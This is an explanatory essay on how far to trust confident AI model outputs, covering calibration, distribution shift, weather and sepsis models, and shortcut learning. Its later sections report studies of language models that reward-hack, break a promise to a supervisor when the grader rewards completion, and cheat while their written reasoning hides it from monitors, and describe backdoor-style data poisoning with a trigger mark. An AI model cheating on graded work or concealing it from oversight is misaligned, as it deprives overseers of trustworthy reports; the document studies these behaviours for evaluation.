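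Undercutting evidence can itself be undercut. In Pollock's example, Herbert's report would count again if the acquaintance who called him incompetent turned out to be unreliable. Likewise, if the hospital had matched the new scanner's images with the wrong patients' diagnoses, the doctor could no longer use the 25% error rate as a reason to discount the model's output.

The hospital might also hold the evidence without knowing it. *The No Defeater Clause* (Graf, 2025) discusses evidence that people lack but should have had, such as an unopened letter on their own desk. A letter on a colleague's desk might also be available to them, but they wouldn't necessarily be at fault for not reading it. A hospital that stores every follow-up diagnosis and the name of every scanner, but never compares them, is like the person with the letter on their own desk. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence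 a person doesn't possess can make a belief unjustified. The doctor can only calculate with what is known, but the hospital can't defend its trust in the classifier by saying that nobody compared the records.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of bad reasoning should always lower confidence in a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the dispute with Aisha, a pilot who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She is right, and her evidence strongly supports her conclusion. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time.

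Defenders of defeat think that Aisha should become much less confident. Flying on over the Pacific would be reckless, and her confidence seems unreasonable for the same reason. Defenders of the right-reason (or steadfast) view reply that hypoxia has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Her gauges and maps support her conclusion as well as before, so they think she should keep it and dismiss the doubt, a response that critics find dogmatic.

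Level-splitters, including the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think Aisha can be confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. This view respects all her evidence, but it is strange to hold both beliefs at once. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could use her own conclusions to judge her track record excellent, and then infer that she was never impaired.

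Lasonen-Aarnio also argues that defeat would need rules too complicated for anyone to follow, because evidence can cast doubt on whether someone has applied any rule correctly, including the rules for handling doubt. Conee replies that a theory of what makes a belief justified doesn't have to be a set of instructions. This answers the objection to defeat in principle, but it doesn't give Aisha a procedure.

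Defenders of defeat often add a principle called Independence, which David Christensen and others support. It requires people to set aside a piece of reasoning when they assess how reliable that reasoning is. Otherwise Aisha could argue that her evidence supports her conclusion, that she reached that conclusion, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. Critics object that it is irrational to ignore good evidence. A sceptical version of the principle requires people to lower their confidence whenever they lack independent reason to trust themselves. Christensen and Katia Vavova prefer a version that requires this only when people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

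Most of this dispute does not carry over to someone who merely reads a model's output. The right-reason view depends on Aisha having evidence that supports her conclusion and reasoning correctly from it. A doctor who hasn't examined the image has only the label, which is weaker evidence once the doctor knows about the scanner, so there is no correct reasoning to stand by. Schoenfield points out that standard probability theory easily handles doubts about instruments and has difficulty only with doubts about one's own reasoning. One difficulty is that higher-order evidence predictably leads ideal reasoners away from the truth. Adjusting the hospital's confidence for the scanner, by contrast, improves the average Brier score.

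Independence does apply to the classifier. A hospital that judged the classifier's reliability on the new scanner by its confidence there, or counted each unverified label as a success, would be arguing as Aisha does when she declares herself immune. To judge reliability, the hospital needs diagnoses from another source. The full dispute also arises for a radiologist who has read the image and then learns that such images mislead radiologists too, because that radiologist, like Aisha, has reasoning to defend.

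### Replacing one's judgement or adding to it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a human authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, a rule called preemption. If the authority is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict, and mixing in your own reasons risks making you less accurate. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out this argument and considers extending it to AI. If the rule does extend to AI, even a doctor who has examined the patient might do best to ignore that examination and follow the model.

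Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 20.6% of cases, and the model is right in 96% of those, so the doctor should follow the model in every disagreement, as preemption recommends. But the doctor's view still helps identify which labels most need checking, because the model is wrong in under 0.3% of cases where the two agree and about 4% of cases where they disagree. A doctor who discards their own view loses this information.

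On the new scanner, the model is right only 75% of the time. If the doctor is still right 80% of the time, the doctor is right in 57% of disagreements. The track-record argument supports deferring to whichever source is more accurate on the kind of case at hand, and an overall record does not establish which one that is.

Lange rejects preemption for AI. A model may not have considered the user's reasons, and an impressive record can tempt users to assume that it has. In his alternative, the total evidence view, an output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. Users defer by default but withhold or revisit that deference under any of four conditions:

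- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been validated.
- Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is a better starting point than preemption because it tells users what to look for. The first two conditions concern undercutting evidence, while the others usually concern rebutting evidence. But taken literally, the conditions would stop users from deferring to the model in almost every case. Every imperfect model makes recurring errors, and a doctor can nearly always find something the model did not consider. The conditions also don't indicate how far trust should fall. A new scanner with a 2% error rate and one with a 25% error rate might both count as outside the validated domain, but they call for very different responses.

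### The relevance test

A simple test narrows these conditions. Evidence *E* matters to a confident output only if

P(correct given the output, its confidence and *E*) ≠ P(correct given the output and its confidence).

Labels given with 99% confidence are right only 75% of the time on the new scanner, so the scanner matters. Last month's error on an old scanner doesn't matter, however memorable it was, if such errors are no more common than 99% confidence implies. The pixel map that highlights grass matters only if labels with such maps are wrong more often than other labels at the same confidence, and it may look damning even if they aren't.

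The test also applies to rebutting evidence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp worry that officials might approve every applicant with a verified address and a history of paying taxes, and so let fraud through. They think a crucial question is how far the system has already taken those facts into account. If it weighed them properly and still flagged the application, an official who counts them in the applicant's favour is counting them twice. If the system never had access to them, they are new evidence.

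Because the test holds the output fixed, the same fact can matter for one label and not for another. The AI in the Swiss screening programme gave cancers much lower scores on the Philips device, which is a reason to doubt an all-clear from that device but not a flagged cancer.

Both sides of the comparison should account for what the user already knows. Studies showing that language models are overconfident should lower a user's trust in a stated 99%, unless the user has already adjusted that figure to match the model's results on similar questions. Similarly, if the hospital's software displayed an "unfamiliar image" warning on every image from the new scanner, the warning would be useful only to a doctor who did not know which scanner took the image. For a doctor who knew, the chance of error would be 25% with or without the warning. Superfluous warnings can also do harm. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp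 concede that users who must weigh many such signals could make worse decisions.

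## Failures on similar cases and changed conditions

The most direct evidence about a confident output is how often the model was right on earlier cases of the same kind. The hospital has this record for its new scanner. Evidence that conditions have changed is weaker, because it gives the hospital a reason to expect a different error rate but doesn't show what that rate is.

### Error rates by task

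A model's error rate can vary widely between tasks, even among answers with the same confidence. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) measured this in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* for Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each. They gave it 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten test sets and counted the errors among answers with a probability of at least 90%. If Jev were calibrated, no more than 10% of those answers would be wrong.

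| Test set | Overall accuracy | Wrong at 90% confidence or more | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 85.2% | 3.9% | 3–5% |
| Hazardous computing | 63.4% | 7.5% | 6–10% |
| DNA and protein sequences | 61.8% | 0% | 0–5% |
| Biology databases | 39.8% | 9.1% | 3–28% |
| Research literature | 40.2% | 38.1% | 21–59% |

The interval is the range of true error rates that fit the results reasonably well. It is wide for research literature because Jev gave only 21 confident answers there, eight of them wrong. Even its lower end is twice the 10% error rate that 90% confidence implies. The worst results among ten tests will look bad partly by chance, but a true error rate of 10% would produce eight or more errors in 21 answers less than one time in a thousand. A user therefore has good reason to discount Jev's confident answers about research literature, but little basis for choosing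 an exact figure to replace 90%.

Overall accuracy does not reveal these differences. Jev answered about 40% of both the database and the literature questions correctly, but its confident answers seem to have been much less reliable on literature. Pooling the tests also hides the problem, since Jev's calibration error was 0.034 across all the questions but as high as 0.193 on a single test. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn against assuming that a confidence cut-off chosen on one dataset will work on another.

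### Missed anomalies and false alarms

The same version of Jev did far worse on computer logs, the automatic records of a system's activity. In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked it to label 115,013 log sessions from HDFS, a file-storage system, as normal or anomalous. Without examples in its prompt, Jev was at least 90% confident on 7,657 sessions and wrong on 86% of those. Nearly all of these errors were false alarms.

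Betthauser and colleagues trained a small model, Lev-3B, on logs from three supercomputers, and its probabilities were close to calibrated on those systems. On HDFS, which they left out of the training, Lev-3B was at least 90% confident on 113,021 sessions and wrong on 2,189 of them, or 1.9%. But 2,105 of those errors were missed anomalies and only 84 were false alarms.

The 1.9% error rate is low mainly because anomalies are rare. Betthauser and colleagues also scored a constant guess that 17.9% of sessions were anomalous, and its calibration error on HDFS was 14.9 percentage points. That implies that about 2.9% of the sessions (some 3,370) were anomalous, so Lev-3B confidently labeled about 62% of the anomalies "normal". It gave the same confident label to 98 or 99% of the normal sessions. The likelihood ratio of an anomaly after such a label is therefore about 0.63, which lowers the probability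 of an anomaly only from 2.9% to 1.9%. An engineer learns little from the label, even though it is nearly always right.

Lev-3B's confident alarms are also less trustworthy than its confident all-clears. The raw counts make the alarms look better only because all-clears vastly outnumber them. Since Lev-3B confidently missed 2,105 anomalies, it could have confidently flagged at most about 1,270 others, so at least 6% of its confident alarms were false, compared with 1.9% of its confident all-clears. An engineer deciding whether to believe one all-clear needs the 1.9% figure, but the 62% matters much more for deciding whether Lev-3B can replace other ways of catching faults.

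Betthauser and colleagues then rescaled the model's confidence by dividing all its raw scores by one constant, which they had fitted without any HDFS data. No labels changed, but 83 of the 84 false alarms fell below 90% confidence, while 1,912 of the 2,105 misses stayed above it. Because the constant was the same for every score, the false alarms must have been close to the cut-off and most of the misses far from it. A version of the model trained on a different pair of systems also erred on HDFS by missing anomalies. It caught only 20% of them, though all its alarms were right.

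Engineers who investigated only the alarms would find the 84 false ones but none of the 2,105 misses. To find misses, they would also need to follow up a sample of the all-clears.

### Two kinds of shift

A change in conditions can alter the mix of inputs a model receives, the right answers for those inputs, or both. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. If *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* given *x*) does not. Under concept shift, P(*y* given *x*) changes, so the same input may have a different right answer than before.

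Suppose the hospital replaces some of its old scanners, so that half of the model's 99% confident outputs are now for scans from the new type of scanner. The overall error rate at that confidence rises from 1% to about 13%, the average of 0.5% and 25%, although the error rate for each type of scanner hasn't changed. This is covariate shift, and the hospital can predict its effect from outcomes it already has.

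Now suppose doctors redefine the disease to include milder cases. The images look the same, but some "healthy" labels that used to be right are now wrong. The hospital can't count these errors using old diagnoses, so it needs new ones made under the new definition. The Dutch tax agency had a similar problem when fraudsters changed their methods and its algorithm still searched for the old pattern.

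Software for detecting shift usually compares new inputs with old ones, because the right answers for the new inputs are not yet known. It can therefore flag a harmless change, such as a scanner that adds a black border to every image, and miss a change in how doctors define a disease. A detected shift is undercutting evidence against the model's old record, which may no longer apply, but it does not show that the model has become worse. The hospital could have radiologists check a sample of the new outputs to find out. Until then, it has more reason to check outputs than to override them.

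### AI weather models and broken records

Weather forecasting is a current test of how learned models perform in conditions beyond past experience. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many now have smaller average errors than physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land areas in 2020, all three AI models predicted wind speed better than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and two of them predicted temperature better at most lead times.

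The researchers then selected the 162,751 cases in which the temperature at some location exceeded its highest value for that month between 1979 and 2017. These were fewer than one in a thousand cases, so they barely affected the averages. In these cases, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times, and the same was true for cold and wind records. The AI forecasts for heat records were too low, and the more the temperature exceeded the previous record, the larger the error.

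Nobody knows in advance which records will fall, so this failure of the models that are more accurate on average is less predictable than it looks. As with the rain forecaster's two dry days, selecting cases by their outcome can make a good model look bad. Many AI weather models are trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record high is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature will be 36°C with 70% probability or 41°C with 30% probability. A model that predicts the average, 37.5°C, will be 3.5 degrees too low if the record falls, even though no other single number has a lower expected squared error.

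Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the first study's lead author, examined how much this matters in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Of the heat records in their 2022 data, HRES missed 47% and Aurora, an AI model, missed 73%. But 65% of the records that HRES predicted did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. So Aurora deserves more trust when it forecasts a record, but its failure to forecast one is less reassuring than HRES's.

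A score that also counted false alarms ranked the AI models above HRES at longer lead times. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, and found that the models contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration.

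Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had anticipated the objection and also compared cases in which both HRES and an AI model forecast a record. A forecaster can identify these cases in advance. HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that such comparisons can depend on which reconstruction of the weather is used as the truth. When both kinds of model had correctly forecast a heat record, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against one reconstruction but larger errors against another.

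Newer AI models avoid much of the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts covering a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that counted both misses and false alarms. These heat results contradict the expectation of Zhang, Fischer and colleagues that ensemble models would have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

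Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and also found them better than the physics-based one on heat and cold records in almost every comparison. The results for wind were mixed, and one AI ensemble did worse throughout. Almost all of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. On the records that did happen, its error was about 3% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

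The study of the older models is therefore still a good reason to doubt an AI forecast that gives a single temperature just below the record, but not to distrust the newer ensembles on heat. An event that sets a local record may also resemble past extremes from other regions in a model's training data. This may be why the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's locally unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well.

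### The Epic sepsis model

An older case from medicine shows how much a model's record can depend on where people use it and what they count as a right answer. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

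*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers disagreed with Epic partly over how to define sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes, which they considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. One of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. So even an accurate performance record can mislead a doctor if it measures how well the model predicts something other than what the doctor wants to know.

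Later test results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The meta-analysis combined 922,754 cases into an average of 0.65, but that average is of little use to any one hospital when the hospitals differ so much. Some of the variation followed a pattern, with the model doing worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre could have used that pattern to question the model before it had any results of its own.

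Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can refit to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had refitted it. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. A doctor who dismissed the new version because of the 2021 study would be relying on evidence about a different model. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, and the older evidence still applies to them.

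The new version's scores also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At these cut-offs, only 13–26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The evaluation also excluded 10–30% of the patients with sepsis at each site because they met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, so the good results do not cover them.

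### Choosing the class of similar cases

Every case belongs to many classes, and the model may have a different error rate in each. Deciding which rate to apply is called the reference class problem. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a 99% confident label to an image of a child from the new scanner. The child belongs to all four of these classes:

| Class | Outputs at 99% confidence | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% interval |
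|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Children | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.2–1.0% |
| New scanner | 200 | 50 | 25% | 20–31% |
| Children on the new scanner | 6 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |

The narrowest class, children imaged on the new scanner, fits this child best but has only six outcomes. The class of all children has 1,000, but 994 of them come from the old scanners, so its low error rate is misleading here. Three of the six outputs from the new scanner were wrong, which is strong evidence that the scanner causes errors for children too, but six outcomes are far too few to establish that it does worse with children than with adults. The best single estimate of the chance of error for this child is therefore somewhat above 25%, and it should move towards the narrow class's rate as more outcomes arrive.

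A useful rule is to take the narrowest class of cases with enough outcomes, but some features have to match even if that leaves few outcomes. The outcomes should come from the same version of the model and be judged by the definition of a right answer that matters to the user. They should also involve the same label at similar confidence, since Lev-3B's alarms and all-clears had different error rates.

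The unit used to measure performance must also match the decision. The sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes. At one of the four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the new version's AUROC was 0.90 when they counted each hospital stay once, and 0.76 when they measured how well each separate score predicted sepsis during the stay. A nurse deciding whether to respond to the latest score should use the lower figure.

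Beyond these requirements, a feature is worth adding only if it is known in advance and passes the relevance test. The user should preferably choose it before looking at the errors. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter, if the tests are independent. A subgroup found by searching through errors therefore needs to be confirmed on new cases.

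The number of outcomes can also be misleading if they aren't independent. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases in which the temperature exceeded a heat record by more than twice its usual year-to-year variation. Some came from neighbouring places that may have been in the same heatwave, so there may have been far fewer than 28 separate events. If all 50 errors on the new scanner came from one week when someone had set it up wrongly, they would be poor evidence of how it performs in other weeks.

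The number of outcomes needed depends on the decision. If the hospital has a radiologist read any image with more than a 5% chance of a wrong label, the six outcomes for children on the new scanner are enough, because their whole interval is above 5%. They are too few to decide whether to override the label, because the interval includes values above and below 50%. To decide that, the hospital would need more confirmed diagnoses from children on the new scanner, and having a radiologist read each of their images would help supply them.

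## Evidence from training, internal workings and tampering

When a hospital installs a new scanner, it has no record of how often its classifier errs on that scanner's images. It may still be able to find out what data the classifier was trained on, which image features the classifier relies on, and whether anyone could have tampered with it. Such evidence can reveal a likely error before anyone has observed one, although it seldom gives an error rate.

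### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on a cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but not in later cases. To illustrate this, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there wasn't, regardless of what the animal looked like.

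Such a classifier correctly labels wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and gets the rest wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, but only three still did after seeing which parts of the images had produced the labels.

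Suppose people use this classifier in a region where 60% of wolf photographs and 30% of husky photographs contain snow. A "wolf" label there is only as strong as snow is as evidence of a wolf, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. In the training photographs, the ratio was infinite, so nothing in training discouraged high confidence.

Shortcuts also arise when nobody selects images to create them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that relied on marks in the corner of chest X-rays or elsewhere in the image. The marks differed between hospitals, and they helped predict pneumonia because it was more common in some of those hospitals than in others.

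People often cannot see the cue. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They recompressed a standard set of training images in 22 ways and varied how strictly they paired each kind of object with one of the 22. Stricter pairing made the resulting models better on test images compressed according to the same scheme, but strict pairing made them worse on the original test images. The models also became better at identifying traces that the researchers had not manipulated, including those left by different makes of camera.

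This is a specific reason to worry about a new scanner, which may leave traces of its own. Training on blurred, recoloured and greyscale copies of the images made models much less sensitive to such traces, so a hospital can ask whether the developer trained the model this way.

### Suspicious cues and false alarms

A cue can be correlated with an answer in the training data without the model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for both correlation and reliance. They mainly used pairs of sentences, and the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is a suspicious cue in these data because the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it is present.

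In their method, an LLM first proposes simple patterns in the text. A program keeps those that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The researchers then check whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, an LLM edits the pattern out of a sentence while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

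Of ten suspicious-looking patterns in the sentence pairs, BERT, an older language model, relied on nine, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on a pattern that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. In two sets of reviews labeled as positive or negative, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 suspicious words, and BERT relied on none of them in the relevant sense. They had expected this because words such as praise are part of what makes a review positive. A user who counted every strong association as a defect would have raised a false alarm in all 13 cases.

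The editing test has weaknesses too. An edit can change more than the pattern, although the label was still correct after 94 of the 100 edits checked. The test also covers only patterns that a program can detect by a fixed rule, so it would miss a bias about a topic or writing style.

Other researchers look for shortcuts inside the model. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the links between concepts in an image classifier and flags any concept the classifier uses for a label but that rarely accompanies the real object. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five cues planted in sound recordings, four of which the models learned to use. The method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. The fourth was wind, which it described only as a continuous sound. Subtler cues may be harder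 to find, and the researchers expect to need more capable models for them.

A search for shortcuts that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a medical classifier is sound. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans using features that people cannot see. A radiologist who inspects a map of the influential pixels could fail to recognise such a shortcut even if the map highlights it.

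### Which cases fail, and in which direction

Showing that a model uses a shortcut makes its errors predictable. The model will tend to give the associated label when the cue appears without what the label describes, and to miss what the label describes when the cue is absent. When the two occur together, it will usually be right. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment designed to measure both kinds of error. The researchers put a coloured square in the corner of some training images of dogs, then tested the model on images of dogs without the square and ships with it.

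Knowing the direction is useful because it tells a user which outputs to doubt. Suppose one of the hospital's old scanners stood in a ward where most patients were ill, and the classifier learned to treat that machine's traces as a sign of disease. If the new scanner leaves similar traces, most of its errors should be false "disease" labels. The 200 outputs at 99% confidence might then divide as follows:

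| Label on the new scanner | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Healthy | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Both | 200 | 50 | 25% |

A doctor who applied the 25% rate to every output would trust the "disease" labels too much and the "healthy" labels far too little. If the hospital's first confirmed diagnoses reveal as many missed cases as false alarms, this shortcut is probably not the main cause of the errors.

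The size of the failure is harder to predict. BERT and RoBERTa both treated shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make that cue misleading, BERT was right 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, while RoBERTa was right 74.5% of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava also count a model as relying on a cue if removing it lowers the label's probability by more than three percentage points, and a drop of that size often would not change the label.

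Correcting a shortcut can cause errors in the opposite direction. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxic online comments, and it classified 92.6% of all comments correctly. When they divided the comments into 16 subgroups, by the demographic group mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic, its accuracy in the worst subgroup was only 59.0%. They also tested a correction that weakened the link between group names and toxicity more than a simpler alternative did. Compared with that alternative, it did better on harmless comments about all eight demographic groups but worse on toxic ones. A user who knew about the old shortcut but not the correction would doubt the model when it labeled comments about these groups toxic, although the errors the correction added were toxic comments labeled harmless.

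### What training rewarded

Developers often train LLMs by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader sometimes accepts bad work, the model can learn to produce whatever the grader accepts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

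This is hard to measure, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

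The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. To validate the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, such as users or the company's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

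The result suggests that a model with this history deserves less trust where a wrong answer could have passed the training checks, such as code that passes the visible tests but does not do the job. The result does not justify the same distrust on every task. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to grading. When researchers told it that such a test would be graded and made the grader visible, it misbehaved there too.

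Training methods also change, so results from o3 may not apply to later models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other current models cheated more than 10% of the time. A rate measured on the model in use should generally count for more than an older model's record, provided the model in use behaves the same way in the benchmark as in ordinary work.

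### When a warning is missing

Developers monitor LLMs' written reasoning for signs of cheating, but training can remove those signs without removing the cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to a model's written reasoning. The run did not produce any released model.

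*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

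Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is evidence of an honest solution only to the extent that a cheating model would have mentioned it. Suppose 10% of solutions are cheats and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions cheating. The odds of a cheat start at 1 to 9. If the reasoning doesn't mention cheating, those odds are multiplied by the share of cheats that go unmentioned. The table applies this calculation to Google's run and to an experiment in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, in which Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models with rewards that encouraged them to exploit hints pointing to wrong answers.

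| Model | Cheats not mentioned | Chance of a cheat after clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Google's run, at the start | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Google's run, at the end | 36.4% | 3.9% |
| Turpin and colleagues, reward training alone | 90% | 9.1% |
| Turpin and colleagues, first taught to admit using hints | 6% | 0.7% |

At the end of Google's run, reasoning that showed no sign of cheating was still some evidence that the model had not cheated. After Turpin and colleagues' ordinary reward training, it was almost no evidence, since it barely changed the chance of a cheat from 10%. Teaching a model to admit that it used hints made it informative again when the model did not mention any. This training does not seem to have made the model's solutions more honest, because the reported figures suggest that the model exploited the hints about as often and usually admitted it.

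A model's written reasoning can fail to reveal cheating even when developers don't penalise the model for writing about it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common penalty for straying from a model's original version led models to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Such reasoning would look the same whether or not the model had cheated, so it is not evidence either way.

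The same applies to the hospital's "unfamiliar image" warning. If the developer had retrained the software because doctors complained of too many warnings, a doctor could not rely on the absence of a warning. The hospital would first have to run images it knows are unfamiliar to the software and count how many still trigger one.

### Tampering

A model's record is an average over the cases people happened to give it, and an attacker can choose different cases. Only 2% of the hospital's images come from the new scanner, but an attacker who can route every image through it will get an error rate of 25% instead of 1%.

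Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one wrong label. If each image had an independent 25% chance of being mislabeled, that chance would be 94% over ten images. On the old scanners, where the error rate is 0.5%, it would be about 5%. The hospital can predict the effect of buying more new scanners, but it can't predict the effect of an attacker who looks for weak points and moves on when the hospital fixes one. Against such an attacker, the relevant error rate is the highest among the cases the attacker can produce.

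An attacker who can alter the training data can create a weak point in the model, which is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning would lower accuracy everywhere, and ordinary tests would reveal it. A more careful attacker could add images that have a small mark and the label "healthy", so that the classifier learns to connect the two. The classifier would still work as well as before on images without the mark, so its test record would be about as likely with the poisoning as without it (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A user therefore cannot weigh 10,000 good results on unmarked images against evidence that somebody tampered with the data.

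Evidence of tampering still affects some outputs more than others. Suppose the hospital learns there is a 5% chance that someone has made the model mislabel every image carrying such a mark. The chance of error stays at 1% for a patient whose images no attacker could have touched. If someone had a motive to obtain a false label for another patient, and there is an even chance that they added the mark to that patient's image, the chance that the mark decided the label is 2.5%. The total chance of error is then about 3.5%, which may be enough to justify a check.

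If the hospital suspects a particular mark, it can add that mark to ordinary images with known diagnoses and see whether the model's labels change, as in the experiment with dogs and ships. If it does not know what to look for, it has to rely on evidence about who supplied the training data and who could have changed it.

### Tainted test records

Test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, as they did with the chest X-rays selected by direction of exposure. Ribeiro and colleagues give another example, in which two classifiers sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, including headers and authors' names, and the other on posts from which the researchers had removed many such clues.

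| Training posts | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Many misleading clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test would have picked the worse classifier, and testing on more posts from the same collection would only have made them more confident in that choice.

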